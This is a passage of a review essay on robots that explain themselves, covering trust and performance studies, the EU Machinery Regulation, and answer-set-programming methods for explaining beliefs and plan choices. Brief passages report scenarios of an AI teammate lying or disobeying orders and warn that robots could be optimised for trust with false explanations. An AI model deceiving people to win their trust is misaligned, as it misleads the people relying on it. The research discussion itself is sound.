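A longer questionnaire before and after the game gives weaker support. Trust fell by 6.35 points without an explanation and by 5.79 points with one. Only the larger drop was statistically significant, but the two are so close that this is little evidence of a difference between the groups. The messages also differed in more than whether they gave a reason, because "I'm busy" is brusque and "first" implies that the robot will come afterwards. A third group that received a polite promise to return, but no reason, would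 have helped to separate the effect of the reason from these other effects. The researchers did not report whether players who regained their trust fought fires any better.

The explanation in the game was true, but the players could not check it, and a false story about a bystander would presumably have repaired their trust just as well. The central worry about using trust as the measure of success is that designers can optimise a robot for trust without making its explanations accurate.

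Explanations do not always increase trust. Zhang, Flathmann and colleagues (2024), in *I know this looks bad, but I can explain*, asked 156 people online about scenarios in which an AI teammate explained what it had done. Explanations increased trust when the AI had disobeyed orders and reduced it when the AI had lied. Webb and colleagues cite an experiment by Esterwood and Robert in which a robot repeatedly let people down. Explanations, apologies, denials and promises all failed to restore trust to its original level.

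Trust in the faulty scout looks like overtrust. People who received explanations rated the ability of a robot with a broken camera at about 6.1 out of 7, close to the 6.39 that others gave to a perfect robot that explained nothing. Wang, Pynadath and Hill argue that explanations had made the faulty robot more useful, since people could now tell when to ignore it, and their data on decisions support this. They contrast their result with earlier experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues, in which people received an explanation before they started work with an unreliable system. That explanation served more or less as an excuse, raising trust without helping people sort good advice from bad. A trust questionnaire would not distinguish the two outcomes, so researchers also need to look at people's decisions.

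Overtrust could do the most harm when a person physically depends on the robot. *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (Young, Lian and colleagues, 2026) studied a four-legged robot guide dog. A large language model, a neural network trained to produce text, turned the robot's camera data and planned route into spoken phrases of about eight words, such as "Chair on left, moving right". Two of the 12 participants were blind or visually impaired, and the other ten were sighted people wearing eye masks.

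Each participant tried three versions of the system, each on two routes. One version mentioned only obstacles and another added the planned route, and both produced a message every three seconds. The third also covered obstacles and the route, but it used more camera frames and produced a message every two seconds. On five-point scales, the slower version that included the route scored 3.74 for satisfaction and the faster version scored 3.26, a significant difference. Their trust scores, 3.81 and 3.49, did not differ significantly after a correction for multiple comparisons. Every version gave explanations, so the study cannot show that explaining is better than not explaining.

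Trust and satisfaction were almost perfectly correlated, at 0.95. Young and colleagues take this as a sign that better explanations would increase trust. But a high correlation would also be likely if participants based both ratings on a single overall impression of the robot.

In interviews, both participants who were blind or visually impaired said they liked the definite tone of the messages. One said it made them feel safe, and the other said the robot "wasn't guessing". Yet the system sometimes announced turns that weren't there, and its object detector missed walls and support beams, some of which participants bumped into. The researchers did not test whether the confident tone made anyone less careful, but fluent messages could plausibly cause overtrust in this way. Researchers who treat higher trust scores on a questionnaire as better would then count this harm as a success.

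### Whether the work goes better and what it costs

Even a correct mental model may not help much. In the scout experiment, self-rated understanding correlated strongly with trust (0.71) but only weakly with mission success (0.18). The rate at which people followed the robot's advice barely correlated with mission success (0.05). Understanding has to bear on a choice the person faces, and the two-sensor report failed because it did not.

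To help, an explanation also has to tell the person something they don't already understand. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja et al., 2021) compared novices and experts who worked with a machine teammate. Explanations improved novices' *situational awareness*, their knowledge of what is happening in the task and what is likely to happen next, but novices also suffered from the extra mental load. Experts performed worse with explanations than without. All these effects were statistically significant. Paleja and colleagues conclude that paying attention to the explanations hurt experts more than the extra information helped them. Experts probably already understand the teammate well enough that they learn little from the explanations, but they still have to spend attention on them.

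Fernandes and Sardinha (2026), in *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, found no gain in performance either. Their 38 participants, most of them keen gamers, cooked onion soup with a computer-controlled partner in the game Overcooked. The partner's software picked each subtask before carrying it out, so it could announce its choice in text or speech, as in "I want to put onion in pot". A continuous display of these choices overwhelmed people in pilot tests, so the researchers limited the messages to moments that mattered for coordination, such as when the player was in the partner's way, and left at least six seconds between them.

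Over four 80-second rounds, players without explanations averaged 125.0 points and players with them 114.2. This result doesn't show whether explanations hurt performance. If they made no difference, a gap this large would turn up by chance about one time in seven (p = .136), and the sample was too small to detect a medium-sized effect. Scores rose fastest among those who heard the messages, at 11.2 points per round, compared with 5.4 in the silent group. That difference was not significant, but it would fit the idea of a head start. Several people who received text said they hadn't noticed it until later rounds.

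These messages were arguably announcements rather than explanations. "I want to put onion in pot" states an intention without giving a reason for it, nobody had asked, and the player could usually see the onion. The partner also sometimes switched subtasks halfway, contradicting what it had just announced. The result is therefore better evidence about running commentary than about answers to why-questions.

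The timing of explanations seems to matter a lot. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (Wang, Calandra and Klös, 2025) cites a virtual search-and-rescue experiment that compared robots that explained always, on request or never. In that experiment, well-timed explanations improved the team's performance. In Wang, Calandra and Klös's own survey, people mostly wanted explanations when the robot surprised them. Natarajan, Xue and colleagues (2023) also consider constant explanation unnecessary and a possible cause of mental overload. They propose a robot that estimates its user's trust and preferences before deciding whether to explain.

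In an emergency, people may not have time for even a one-sentence explanation. *Help or Hindrance* (Tanjim, St. George and colleagues, 2025) studied a robotic crash cart, a trolley of medical supplies that could speak and flash lights while a team practised resuscitation on a manikin. A researcher in the room controlled it. In the pilot study, the cart said things like "Kindly open drawer 1", and people shuffled through the drawers while they waited for it to finish. The researchers shortened this to "Drawer 1" for the main study of 84 people. Teams rated the cart most useful and easiest to use when it spoke the drawer numbers and flashed its lights as reminders to give medication. These are people's own ratings, and the study tested cues rather than explanations. But if a four-word instruction was too long, an explanation probably would be too.

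Nayyar and colleagues (2020) raise a similar concern about robots that guide people out of a building. Giving a reason might persuade people to follow the robot, but it might also slow the evacuation, and human emergency staff train to avoid conversation for that reason. One answer is to explain at a quieter moment. LeMasurier and colleagues (2024) compared robots that predicted a problem and explained it in advance with robots that explained a failure afterward. People trusted the robots that explained in advance more, and rated their explanations more understandable and timely. These are again ratings, so they don't show whether anyone worked faster as a result.

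The benefits and drawbacks of explaining thus depend on the team. Explaining seems most worthwhile when the robot can make mistakes and the person has time to listen and can act on the answer, and least worthwhile when the person is an expert in a hurry. Baxter's table is a favourable setting because nothing is urgent and the robot can wait until someone asks. But the strongest result in favour of explaining comes from a simulated scout, and neither that result nor the unfavourable ones involved a physical robot that people could question. It is reasonable to expect that explaining improves joint work with a robot like Baxter, but this has not been established.

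### Debugging and accountability

A robot's explanations could do nothing for teamwork and still be worth having, because people other than its teammates need to know its reasons.

A programmer looking for a fault has different needs from the person working with the robot. The programmer has time, can read technical detail and doesn't need the robot to seem trustworthy. A good explanation may rightly lower their trust by revealing that the camera misses gunmen or that a rule treats a two-armed robot as if it had one arm. The explanation succeeds if it helps them find and fix the fault. By that standard, the scout's sensor report was better than its confidence level, even though the team did about equally well with either. Paleja and colleagues' finding about experts doesn't count against using explanations to find faults, because those experts were doing a job with the machine rather than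 repairing it.

Accountability means being able to establish afterwards what happened and who should answer for it. If Baxter drops a block on someone's hand, the injured person, their employer or an investigator may want to know which belief or rule led to the movement. The explanation has to be faithful, and it needs a record from the time of the accident, because a robot that learns new axioms could otherwise reconstruct its decision from rules it did not yet have. Even a faithful explanation won't settle who was responsible. A false belief that the gripper was empty might come from the vision software, from the person who wrote an axiom or from someone who moved the block when the camera could not see it.

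From 20 January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) will require manufacturers, where relevant, to design some machines to communicate their planned actions to operators in a comprehensible way. The regulation gives "what it is going to do and why" as an example. The requirement applies to machines that have wholly or partly "self-evolving behaviour or logic" and operate with varying levels of autonomy. It could well cover a robot that learns new axioms as it works, but might not cover one with a fixed set of handwritten rules.

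The requirement is one of the regulation's ergonomics rules, which aim to reduce operators' discomfort, fatigue and stress. It is therefore closer to the argument about teamwork than to the one about accountability, and it covers what a machine is about to do rather than what it did before an accident. Manufacturers will have to comply whether or not explanations improve the team's performance. The clause requires communication that operators can understand, but it includes no test of whether the stated reason is the one that produced the action.

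## Explaining why the robot believes something

When a robot's belief comes from readable rules, anyone who doubts its stated reason can check that the program contains the rule and that the answer set contains the rule's conditions. Finding the reason takes some work, because the answer set doesn't record it. Fandinno and Schulz (2018), in *Answering the "why" in Answer Set Programming*, observe that a solver works by guessing and checking. The most direct answer to why a set of beliefs is a solution is therefore that it meets the definition of an answer set, which is true but doesn't help the person asking.

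### Tracing a belief back to its support

Mota and Sridharan adapted belief tracing from earlier methods that built proof trees for classical logic. The procedure starts with one belief and the answer set that contains it:

1. Find every axiom whose head matches the belief.
2. Replace the axiom's variables with the objects in question, and check each condition in its body against the answer set.
3. For each axiom that passes, add a branch to a tree with the belief at its root, and store the axiom and its conditions there.
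4. Treat those conditions as new beliefs to explain, and repeat until no axiom supports the belief at the end of any branch.

Mota and Sridharan's example is an object that the robot believes to be unstable. Let it be the large cube on the small can from earlier. The program has two relevant axioms, again in shortened notation:

```
¬holds(stable(A), I)     ←  holds(small_base(A), I)
holds(small_base(A), I)  ←  holds(below(B, A), I), small(B), large(A)
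```

Someone asks why the robot believes that the cube is unstable. The head of the first axiom matches when A is the cube. Its only condition is that the cube has a small base, and the answer set contains that belief, so the procedure adds a branch. The small base is now the belief to explain. The second axiom matches it, with the can as B, and the answer set contains all three of its conditions. Neither axiom has any of those conditions as its head, so the tracing stops with this tree:

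```
The cube is unstable.
└── The cube has a small base.
    ├── The can is below the cube.
    ├── The can is small.
    └── The cube is large.
```

The robot builds its answer from the bottom row: the can is below the cube, the can is small, and the cube is large. It leaves out the middle of the tree. "Because it has a small base" would be just as faithful but probably lead to a second question.

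Belief tracing also works across time. At step 3 of the plan for the orange block, Baxter believes that the blue block is on the table. Nothing happened to the blue block at step 2, so the matching rule is inertia, which leads back to the same belief one step earlier. That belief matches the causal law for putting things down, which applies because Baxter put the block on the table at step 1. The useful answer is "Because I put it there at step 1". In a long plan, a trace may pass through inertia dozens of times, and listing every pass would make the answer tedious.

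### Reasons that consist of missing information

A classical proof tree contains only statements that hold. Rules for inertia and defaults also have `not` conditions, which hold because a statement is absent from the answer set. For example, a trace through the default about towers ends at `not stable(cube)` because there is no belief to trace further. A complete answer would be that the cube is large, the can is small, and the robot has no reason to think the cube is stable. Someone who has just glued the tower together needs the last part to see what information the robot is missing.

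The four steps of belief tracing don't specify what to do with such a condition. Researchers in answer set programming have worked out several options and disagree about how much an explanation should include.

Pontelli and colleagues introduced *off-line justifications*, which are graphs that link each statement, true or false, to the statements it depends on. They explain why the robot doesn't believe something as fully as why it does. Fandinno and Schulz describe three ways to account for a false statement: no rule could conclude it; the graph shows a failed condition for each rule that could; or the solver assumed it was false. If the robot's program had a rule that glued objects are stable, the graph for the cube would continue past "not stable" to "not glued", and end there because no rule or fact concludes that anything is glued.

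*Causal justifications* leave out absences. Fandinno and Schulz explain why with the example of a shooting. Suzy pulls a trigger, the gunpowder explodes, the bullet hits Billy and he dies. The program contains exceptions for wet gunpowder and bulletproof vests, but it would be odd to say that Billy died because the gunpowder was dry. A program with realistic common sense might have hundreds of exceptions to each rule, and listing the ones that didn't apply would make the answer hard to find. Fandinno and Schulz cite work by Hitchcock and Knobe, who found that people ordinarily regard causes as departures from what is normal.

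Both positions seem right for different listeners. A visitor who asks about the cube doesn't need to hear that nobody has glued it, but that is the most informative part of the explanation for the person who did glue it. A robot could leave out such absences by default and mention them when the person disputes the belief, since a dispute suggests that the person knows about an exception the robot has missed.

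### Beliefs that could have gone the other way

Sometimes an absence depends on the very belief it supports. The donkey program from Eiter and colleagues is an example:

```
sold(D)      ←  donkey(D), old(D), not musician(D)
musician(D)  ←  donkey(D), not sold(D)
old(D)       ←  donkey(D), age(D, A), A > 10
```

Suppose the solver returns the answer set in which the manager sells the 25-year-old donkey, and someone asks why. Under the first rule, the manager sells it because it is a donkey, it is old, and it is not a musician. The reason it is not a musician is that the manager sold it. The rules allow this circular reasoning because it depends on `not`, but they equally allow the opposite outcome, so an honest explanation must include the fact that the solver chose freely between the two.

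Eiter and colleagues tried three existing tools on the question. xASP2, which builds on off-line justifications, first derives what follows from the rules without guessing, then finds a minimal set of further statements to assume false. Its graph for the sale marks "musician" as an assumption. s(CASP), a solver that searches backwards from a question, produces text that ends by assuming that the donkey is sold. xclingo uses *support graphs*, which link each belief to a rule that derives it and to that rule's positive conditions. Its graph shows only that the animal is a donkey and is old, so someone who saw only this graph could easily think that the donkey's age was enough to determine the sale.

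A robot with two answer sets also has to be careful about what it claims to believe. *REBA* counts a statement as a consequence of the robot's knowledge and observations only if it is true in every model, meaning every course of events that fits both. So the robot may conclude that the donkey is old, but not that it is sold. It could say "I am assuming" before a statement that holds only in the answer set it is using. Eiter and colleagues treat "why is this in the answer set?" and "why is this in every answer set?" as different questions, and fewer methods address the second directly.

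The constraint that no musician may be over 21 makes the sale certain. But belief tracing and support graphs look for rules by their heads, and a constraint has no head, so they would give the same reasons for the sale as before and leave out the constraint. Eiter and two colleagues have developed a contrastive method that does find it. To explain why the donkey is sold rather than being a musician, the method looks for a similar program in which the donkey is a musician and reports what had to change, which here is the removal of the constraint.

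### Reasons that go round in a circle

Circles without `not` are a different matter. Baxter's program states that A is above B if B is below A. The converse looks harmless, since it is true of any table:

```
above(A, B) if below(B, A)
below(B, A) if above(A, B)
```

If the pig and the apple stand side by side, the robot won't believe that the pig is above the apple and the apple is below the pig, even though these two beliefs satisfy both axioms and each is a reason for the other. The solver leaves them out because an answer set has to be the smallest set that satisfies the rules, and a smaller set without either belief also satisfies these axioms.

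Li, Salazar and Gupta (2021), in *Graph-based Interpretation of Normal Logic Programs*, give an everyday example in which Jack drinks wine if Jill does, and Jill drinks wine if Jack does. In answer set programming, neither of them drinks. An alternative called co-stable semantics also allows a second solution, in which both do. That might suit two people who are waiting for each other to start, but it would not suit a robot that has to know where things are, because two beliefs could then support each other without any observation to support either.

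The solver's strictness keeps unsupported circles out of the answer set, but an explanation can still go in a circle. Suppose the blue block is on the orange block, and someone asks why the robot believes that the blue block is above the orange one. The first axiom derives this from the belief that the orange block is below the blue one. Two axioms support that belief. One derives it from the robot's observation that the blue block is on the orange one. The other, the new converse, derives it from the belief that the blue block is above the orange one, which is the belief being explained. All the conditions hold, so the four steps accept both branches, and the second never reaches a point where no axiom applies.

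A programmer can prevent this by abandoning any branch that returns to a belief already on its path. The formal methods have equivalent rules. An off-line justification may not support a true statement through a circle of positive links, and a support graph counts as an explanation only if it has no cycles. Off-line justifications can, however, contain circles among false statements. For example, the pig is not above the apple because the apple is not below the pig, and the apple is not below the pig because the pig is not above it. This is acceptable because nothing outside the circle supports either belief.

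### What each method can explain

| Method | Why the robot holds a belief | Why it lacks a belief | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief tracing | A tree of axioms and the beliefs that satisfy them | Not covered by the four steps, except for actions it rejected | No stated treatment of `not` conditions or circles |
| Off-line justifications | A graph that ends in facts, absences and assumptions | Yes | Original version covers neither choice rules nor rules with "or" in the head |
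| Causal justifications | A graph of the rules applied, with alternative causes kept apart | Only in an extended version | Basic version omits absences |
| xASP2 | A tree-like graph with a minimal set of assumptions | Yes | No rules with "or" in the head, no weak constraints |
| xclingo | A support graph, optionally in the programmer's own words | No | No weak constraints, no counting or summing in rules |

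Belief tracing can explain "the cube is not stable", which is written with `¬`, in the same way as any other statement in the answer set. "The robot does not believe that the can is glued" means that a statement is missing from the answer set, so explaining it requires a method that can explain missing statements.

Eiter and colleagues name several gaps that matter for robots. There are more methods than working tools. Most of the tools rebuild the reasoning after the solver has finished, which can take too long for a conversation if the program is large. Most also work on a version of the program in which particular objects have already replaced the variables, so the explanation leaves out the general rule. And they handle one answer set at a time. If a robot has eight plans and someone asks why five of them move the duck first, the tools can explain each of the five but not what they have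 in common.

Nearly all the tools require technical expertise, which is the most relevant limitation for a robot's human partner. xclingo partly addresses this by letting programmers attach a plain sentence to each rule, which the tool shows instead of the rule's technical name.

### Changing a belief about the past

Sridharan's group has published a dialogue with a simulated robot that delivers objects around a building. A person asks why it believes that a heavy encyclopedia is in the study. The robot replies that it assumed at time 0 that the encyclopedia was in the library, observed it in the study at time 4, and restored consistency by inferring that the book had been there since time 0.

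The first belief comes from the default that books are usually in the library. Inertia carries it forward to step 4, where the robot sees the encyclopedia in the study. *REBA*'s encoding includes a *reality check*, a constraint that eliminates any answer set in which a predicted value differs from an observed one. To keep an answer set, the program now needs a consistency-restoring rule. *Towards a Theory of Intentions for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2019) gives one for books:

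```
¬loc(X, library)  ←+  book(X)
```

The plus sign marks the rule as a last resort. *SPARC* (Balai, Gelfond and Zhang, 2013) describes the system that computes answer sets for Sridharan's robots, and calls the idea behind such rules the Contingency Axiom. Under this axiom, anything may be an exception to a default, but exceptions are so rare that the reasoner should ignore them whenever it can. Once the robot treats the encyclopedia as an exception, it no longer assumes where the book started, and the study is the only starting location consistent with what the robot saw later.

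A negative observation can also change a belief about the past. In *REBA*, textbooks are typically in the main library, failing that in the auxiliary library, and failing that in the office. If the robot sees at step 1 that a textbook is not in the main library, it concludes that the book was in the auxiliary library from the start.

The robot's answer about the encyclopedia combines information from three places. "I assumed it was in the library" comes from an earlier answer set, because the current one puts the book in the study at time 0. The sighting comes from the robot's record of observations, and the final inference comes from the current answer set. A robot that kept only its latest answer set could not say what it used to believe. Belief tracing alone would also miss the sighting, because in *REBA*'s encoding, observations after the initial state affect beliefs only through the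 reality check, which is a constraint and has no head. An explanation of a revised belief therefore has to add the observation that ruled out the old one.

The answer also depends on which exceptions the programmer thought of. If the program doesn't allow for a book to move unless the robot moves it, the robot can only explain the encyclopedia being in the study as an exception to the default. It then says that the encyclopedia was there all along, even though someone may have carried it there ten minutes earlier. This answer accurately reports the robot's reasoning but may well be false.

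Suppose the programmer adds another last-resort rule, which lets an unseen person move a book. There are now two kinds of explanation for why the robot saw the encyclopedia in the study. Either the encyclopedia was always there, or it started in the library and somebody moved it at one of the four steps before the robot saw it. Each explanation uses one last-resort rule. Under the definition in SPARC, the solver must use as few of these consistency-restoring rules as possible, so the explanations tie and it may return any of them.

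Now suppose the program also contains the default that books missing from the library are in the office. If the encyclopedia was in the study from the start, it is an exception to both defaults. The explanation that an unseen person moved it still needs only one exception, so the robot prefers that one. It will now say that somebody moved the book, although it has seen nothing new and learned nothing about how often people move books. Counting exceptions is a crude substitute for judging how likely they are. CR-Prolog, the language on which SPARC is based, allows a programmer to state preferences among exceptions, and Balai and colleagues planned to give SPARC a similar feature.

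Explanation tools are poorly equipped for this kind of reasoning. Balai and colleagues implement last-resort rules by translating them into *weak constraints*, which a solver can violate but violates as seldom as possible. Of the eight tools whose language support Eiter and colleagues compare, only DWASP accepts weak constraints, and DWASP is a debugger for programs that have no answer set. Once the solver has selected its exceptions, they behave like ordinary rules, so an ordinary tool can explain what follows from them, but not why the robot assumed those exceptions rather than others. Eiter and colleagues found no method designed to answer that question, and suggest rephrasing it as why no answer set has a lower penalty.

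The translation labels every exception that the solver uses, but its final step deletes the labels from the answer set. A robot that has to explain its revised beliefs should keep them, which would take a small change to the software.

### Choosing one reason out of several

A belief often has more than one good proof. Suppose a large box stands on a small toy duck. One axiom implies that the box is unstable because its base is small, and another implies that it is unstable because the duck's surface is irregular. The answer set satisfies the conditions of both axioms, so belief tracing produces two branches. A later version of Baxter's software picks one of the branches at random, and its developers left a comparison of the options to future work.

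Either branch gives a true reason, but choosing one at random can mislead someone who wants to fix the tower. A person who hears only about the irregular surface may replace the duck with a small, flat block, and the box will be unstable because its base is still too small. A person who asks the same question twice may get two different answers and conclude that the robot is making them up.

Faithfulness doesn't settle which reason to give, because both axioms are in the program and both apply. One could try to find out which rule the solver used. Béatrix and colleagues explain beliefs this way for ASPeRiX, a solver that builds its answer sets by choosing rules and can report the ones it applied. But most solvers don't work like that, and the person asking usually doesn't care about the order in which a solver tries its rules.

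Some methods have a principle for choosing among explanations. Erdem and Oztok's method can look for the shortest explanation or for several different ones. xASP2 minimizes its assumptions, and UCOREXPLAIN follows a user-specified order of preference. Causal justifications distinguish causes that work together from causes that are each sufficient alone, which provides the information needed to choose but doesn't make the choice. For the box, they would show that the small duck and the large box together give it a small base, and that the irregular surface is a separate cause.

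The best proof to give depends on what the listener wants to know, and it is not always the shortest. When asked why it believed that a ball was on the blue cube, Baxter replied that it had observed the ball there. In a simulated scene, the robot was asked why it believed that a white cube was on a green cylinder, and it replied that it had put the cube there. Either kind of answer could suit either question. The observation is more useful to someone who doubts that the robot's grip is reliable, and the action to someone who wonders how the cube got there.

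A better rule would therefore depend on why the person is asking. If the person wants to change the outcome, the robot should give every independent reason, because removing one of them will not be enough. If the person only wants to know whether to trust the belief, one reason is enough, preferably the one based on the most reliable evidence. The rule would also have to account for what the person already knows. For example, someone who can see that the duck is small may not know that the robot considers its surface irregular.

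Even without any of this, a programmer could improve on a random choice with little work. Putting the branches in a fixed order would make the robot give the same answer each time. When the robot gives only one of two reasons, it could also say that there is another.

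## Explaining why the robot did one thing and not another

Decisions are harder to explain than beliefs, because choosing one action means passing over others, and the answer set covers only the plan that the robot followed. Mota and Sridharan's robot can still explain a good deal from that plan, using one procedure for actions it took and another for actions it didn't take.

### Why the robot took an action

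An early action in a plan usually makes a later one possible. To explain an action, the robot therefore looks ahead:

1. For each later action in the plan, find the executability conditions that could have ruled it out.
2. Fill in the objects, and check whether each condition held when the robot took the action in question and no longer held one step later.
3. If so, give the later action and the removed condition as the reason.

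Suppose someone asks Baxter why it picked up the blue block at step 0. Two actions came later, and these are the conditions that matter:

| Later action | What would rule it out | Step 0 | Step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the blue block on the table | The blue block is not in the hand | True | False |
| Pick up the orange block | The orange block is below the blue block | True | False |
| Pick up the orange block | The robot is holding the blue block | False | True |

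The second row gives the answer we already know, that Baxter had to pick up the orange block, which was below the blue one. The third row fails the test because picking up the blue block created that obstacle rather than removing it.

The first row passes too. Baxter could truthfully reply that it had to put the blue block on the table and didn't have it in its hand yet, but that answer wouldn't help anyone. The procedure has no step for choosing between the two reasons. A programmer could make the robot prefer the later action that is closest to the goal, which would select the correct row here.

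The answer also gives only one of the reasons that connect an action to the goal. In one simulated scene, the goal was to put a pitcher on a red block. When asked why it had picked up a green can, the robot replied that it had to pick up the white block, which was below the can. Someone who doesn't see what the white block has to do with the pitcher must ask again. The three steps find no reason for the last action in a plan, because no action comes after it. The robot takes that action to achieve the goal itself, so it also needs to check whether the action achieved part of the goal.

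### Why the robot did not take an action

To explain why it didn't take an action, the robot looks for a rule against it. It finds each executability condition that has the action in its head, fills in the objects, and checks whether the body holds in the answer set at the step in question. If so, the robot gives the body as the reason.

At step 1, Baxter put the blue block on the table. Someone asks why it didn't put the block on the tennis ball. The relevant condition is:

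```
¬occurs(putdown(R, A, B), I)  ←  has_surface(B, irregular)
```

When B is the tennis ball, the body is the statement that the ball has an irregular surface. The answer set contains that statement, so Baxter replies, "Because the tennis ball has an irregular surface."

Belief tracing can add to the answer by showing where the robot's beliefs came from. In the scene with the pitcher, the robot could not pick up the white block at step 0 because the block was below the green can. The robot explained that it believed this because its camera had shown the can on the block.

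People often don't say which moment they mean when they ask why a robot didn't do something. When someone asked why the robot hadn't put the white block on a mug, it considered the one step when it put the white block somewhere else. With two such steps in the plan, the question would have been ambiguous, a problem Mota and Sridharan left for later work.

They tested both procedures on 100 plans for real scenes and 100 for simulated ones, comparing the literals in each answer with a reference answer prepared partly by hand. In the real scenes, a robot that could use its learned axioms included 94% of the expected literals when explaining an action it had taken, and all of them when explaining one it hadn't. Without those axioms, the figures were 65% and 69%, because the robot couldn't cite rules it didn't have.

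The perfect score doesn't show how well the robot explains why it didn't take an action that it could have taken. To write the "why not" questions, the researchers took an action from the plan, changed one of its details at random, and asked why the robot could not perform the altered action, which implies that something made it impossible.

### Possible actions that would not have helped

Mota and Sridharan also give an example in which the robot has to put a yellow ball on the orange block. Someone asks afterwards why it didn't pick up the toy pig, and it replies, "Because the pig is not related to the goal."

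This answer is sensible, but the procedure for actions not taken would not produce it. Suppose the pig stands free on the table when Baxter sets out to pick up the orange block. At step 0, no rule prevents Baxter from picking up the pig, so the procedure finds no reason. At step 1 it finds one, because Baxter is holding the blue block and cannot pick up anything else. That reply would be true but misleading, since Baxter would not have reached for the pig even if its hand had been empty.

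The two procedures don't define "related to the goal". It can't just mean that the object is named in the goal, because Baxter had to move the blue block to pick up the orange one, and the goal named only the orange block. The pig would have mattered as much as the blue block if it had been standing on the orange block.

A better test is to force Baxter to pick up the pig at step 0 and run the planner again. The planner finds no plan of three or four actions, but it finds one of five, in which Baxter picks up the pig, puts it down, and then carries out its original plan. Picking up the pig is therefore "not related to the goal" in a sense that someone can check, because it adds two actions that can be removed without affecting the result.

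### Trying out the person's alternative

Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, turn this idea into a general method. They first collected 168 questions from 15 people who had watched videos of three plans. All but 11 were why-questions. Participants most often asked why the plan included a particular action (75 questions), followed by why it used one action rather than another at a given point (35) and why it left an action out (17). Krarup and colleagues count about 90% of the questions as contrastive, although this presumably depends on reading a plain "why do this?" as "why do this rather than not do it?".

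In one system, the person selects a type of question and fills in the action. The software turns the question into a constraint and runs the same planner again. To force an action, it creates a fact that only this action can make true and adds that fact to the goal. To forbid an action, it creates a fact that the action would make false and requires that fact to stay true until the end of the plan. Another program checks the new plan against the original rules, and the person sees both plans side by side.

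In one example, two robots, Tom and Jerry, have to deliver two pallets in a warehouse. A robot must set up a shelf before either of them can unload there, and it can't do this while carrying a pallet. In the original plan, Tom sets up the shelves and Jerry delivers both pallets, which takes 20.003 units of time. Someone notices that Tom drives past the second pallet and asks why it doesn't load it. The planner finds a plan in which Tom loads it, but that plan takes 23.502 units, so the explanation is that loading the pallet would have made the job slower.

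The person could also ask why Tom set up the shelf beside the pallet instead of loading the pallet *at that moment*. The software then keeps the plan up to that point and forces Tom to load the pallet next. This leaves both robots carrying pallets with no shelf ready and neither able to set one up, so no plan exists. Loading the pallet would have made the task either slower or impossible to complete, depending on how much of the original plan stays fixed. A robot that takes spoken questions would have to find out which version of the question the person means.

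Replanning shows how much time an alternative would add, but it may not show why. Late in the original plan, Tom drives to another shelf for no obvious purpose. If the software forbids this, the plan again takes 23.502 units. The person can see that the drive saved time, but has to compare the plans to discover that Tom was blocking Jerry's way. Looking ahead, as Baxter does, would show directly that Tom moved because Jerry had to drive to the shelf where Tom was standing.

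Looking ahead can justify an unnecessary action, but replanning can correct this. Suppose a poor plan makes Baxter pick up the blue block, put it back on the orange one, pick it up again, and then move it to the table. If someone asks why Baxter put the blue block back, looking ahead gives the reason that Baxter needed an empty hand to pick up the orange block. Replanning without putting the blue block back produces a plan that is two actions shorter, which shows that the action was unnecessary.

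The planner can also satisfy a request in a way that defeats its purpose. When the question was why Tom didn't set up shelf 4, which neither pallet needed, the planner added a detour for Tom to set it up and left the rest of the plan unchanged. The new plan took 23.004 units, but the extra time came only from the useless detour. Krarup and colleagues tried a stricter version in which the forced action had to contribute to a goal. In the resulting plan, which took 29.003 units, Tom unloaded a pallet at shelf 4 and immediately loaded it again.

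To answer questions in this way, a robot has to keep its plan, along with the facts, rules and goal it had when it planned and the measure it used to compare plans. It doesn't need a record of its search for the plan.

This method can only give reasons about consequences: the alternative would have been slower, more expensive or impossible. Such a reason may be true without describing how the robot decided, because the planner may never have evaluated the alternative. If the planner always finds the quickest plan, "that would have been slower" is close to a faithful explanation. Many planners don't guarantee this, and the person's suggestion may turn out to be better. The honest explanation is then that the planner didn't find it. Krarup and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't explain the planning process, and when no plan exists, it doesn't explain why.

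### Comparing whole plans

A robot sometimes has two complete plans before it acts. Olivares-Alarcos, Foix and colleagues (2025), in *Ontological Foundations for Contrastive Explanatory Narration of Robot Plans*, give the example of a person who asks a robot for a drink without saying which. The robot can bring tea from the microwave or cola from the fridge:

| Plan | Tasks | Cost | Expected duration |
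|---|---|---|---|
| Bring tea | 6 | 27 | 27 seconds |
| Bring cola | 8 | 59 | 59 seconds |

The robot stores these figures in an *ontology*, a formal vocabulary of kinds of things and the relations between them, with rules for inferring new facts. Under these rules, a lower number is better for all three qualities. The robot infers from the table that bringing tea is cheaper, faster and shorter. A plan must be better on every quality to be better overall, so the robot concludes that bringing tea is the better plan.

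An algorithm called ACXON then writes the explanation. It collects what the robot knows about both plans, removes whatever is the same for both, and groups the rest into sentences. At the lowest level of detail, it reports only how the plans compare. The second level adds the plans' tasks and qualities, and the third adds the figures and the order of the tasks. The text is accurate but clumsy, as in "'bringing tea' is better plan than and is cheaper plan than 'bringing cola'". In later work, a large language model rewrites it.

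Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues compared ACXON with an older algorithm that described each plan separately. They used 30 pairs of plans from three standard planning problems and estimated how long a robot would take to speak each text at 160 words per minute:

| Level of detail | Older algorithm | ACXON |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 seconds | 9 seconds |
| 2 | 171 seconds | 101 seconds |
| 3 | 783 seconds | 259 seconds |

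ACXON's explanation takes longer at the first level because the older algorithm reports only that both things are plans. At the third level, ACXON's is almost nine minutes shorter, but it still lasts four minutes, and few people would listen for that long. The researchers suggest starting with the short version and giving more on request. They also describe limiting the comparison to chosen aspects, such as cost and duration, which cuts the drinks example from 15 facts to 7.

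These tests measured the length of the texts, not whether people understood them. The plans in each pair also solved different problems, so they were not alternatives for the same job. For example, a plan for an easy delivery will be shorter than a plan for a hard one, but the difference in length is not a reason to choose it.

The method would fill a gap in Baxter's explanations. In the earlier choice between putting the blue block on the table and putting it on the green block, the two plans might match on all three qualities. The ontology has a relation for equivalent plans, so Baxter could report that neither was better. The method would be less useful if one plan were faster and the other had fewer tasks. The rules then wouldn't determine which plan is better unless the programmer added another rule, for example that speed matters more. The robot would still have to act, and ACXON could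 list the differences between the plans but not identify which one decided the choice.

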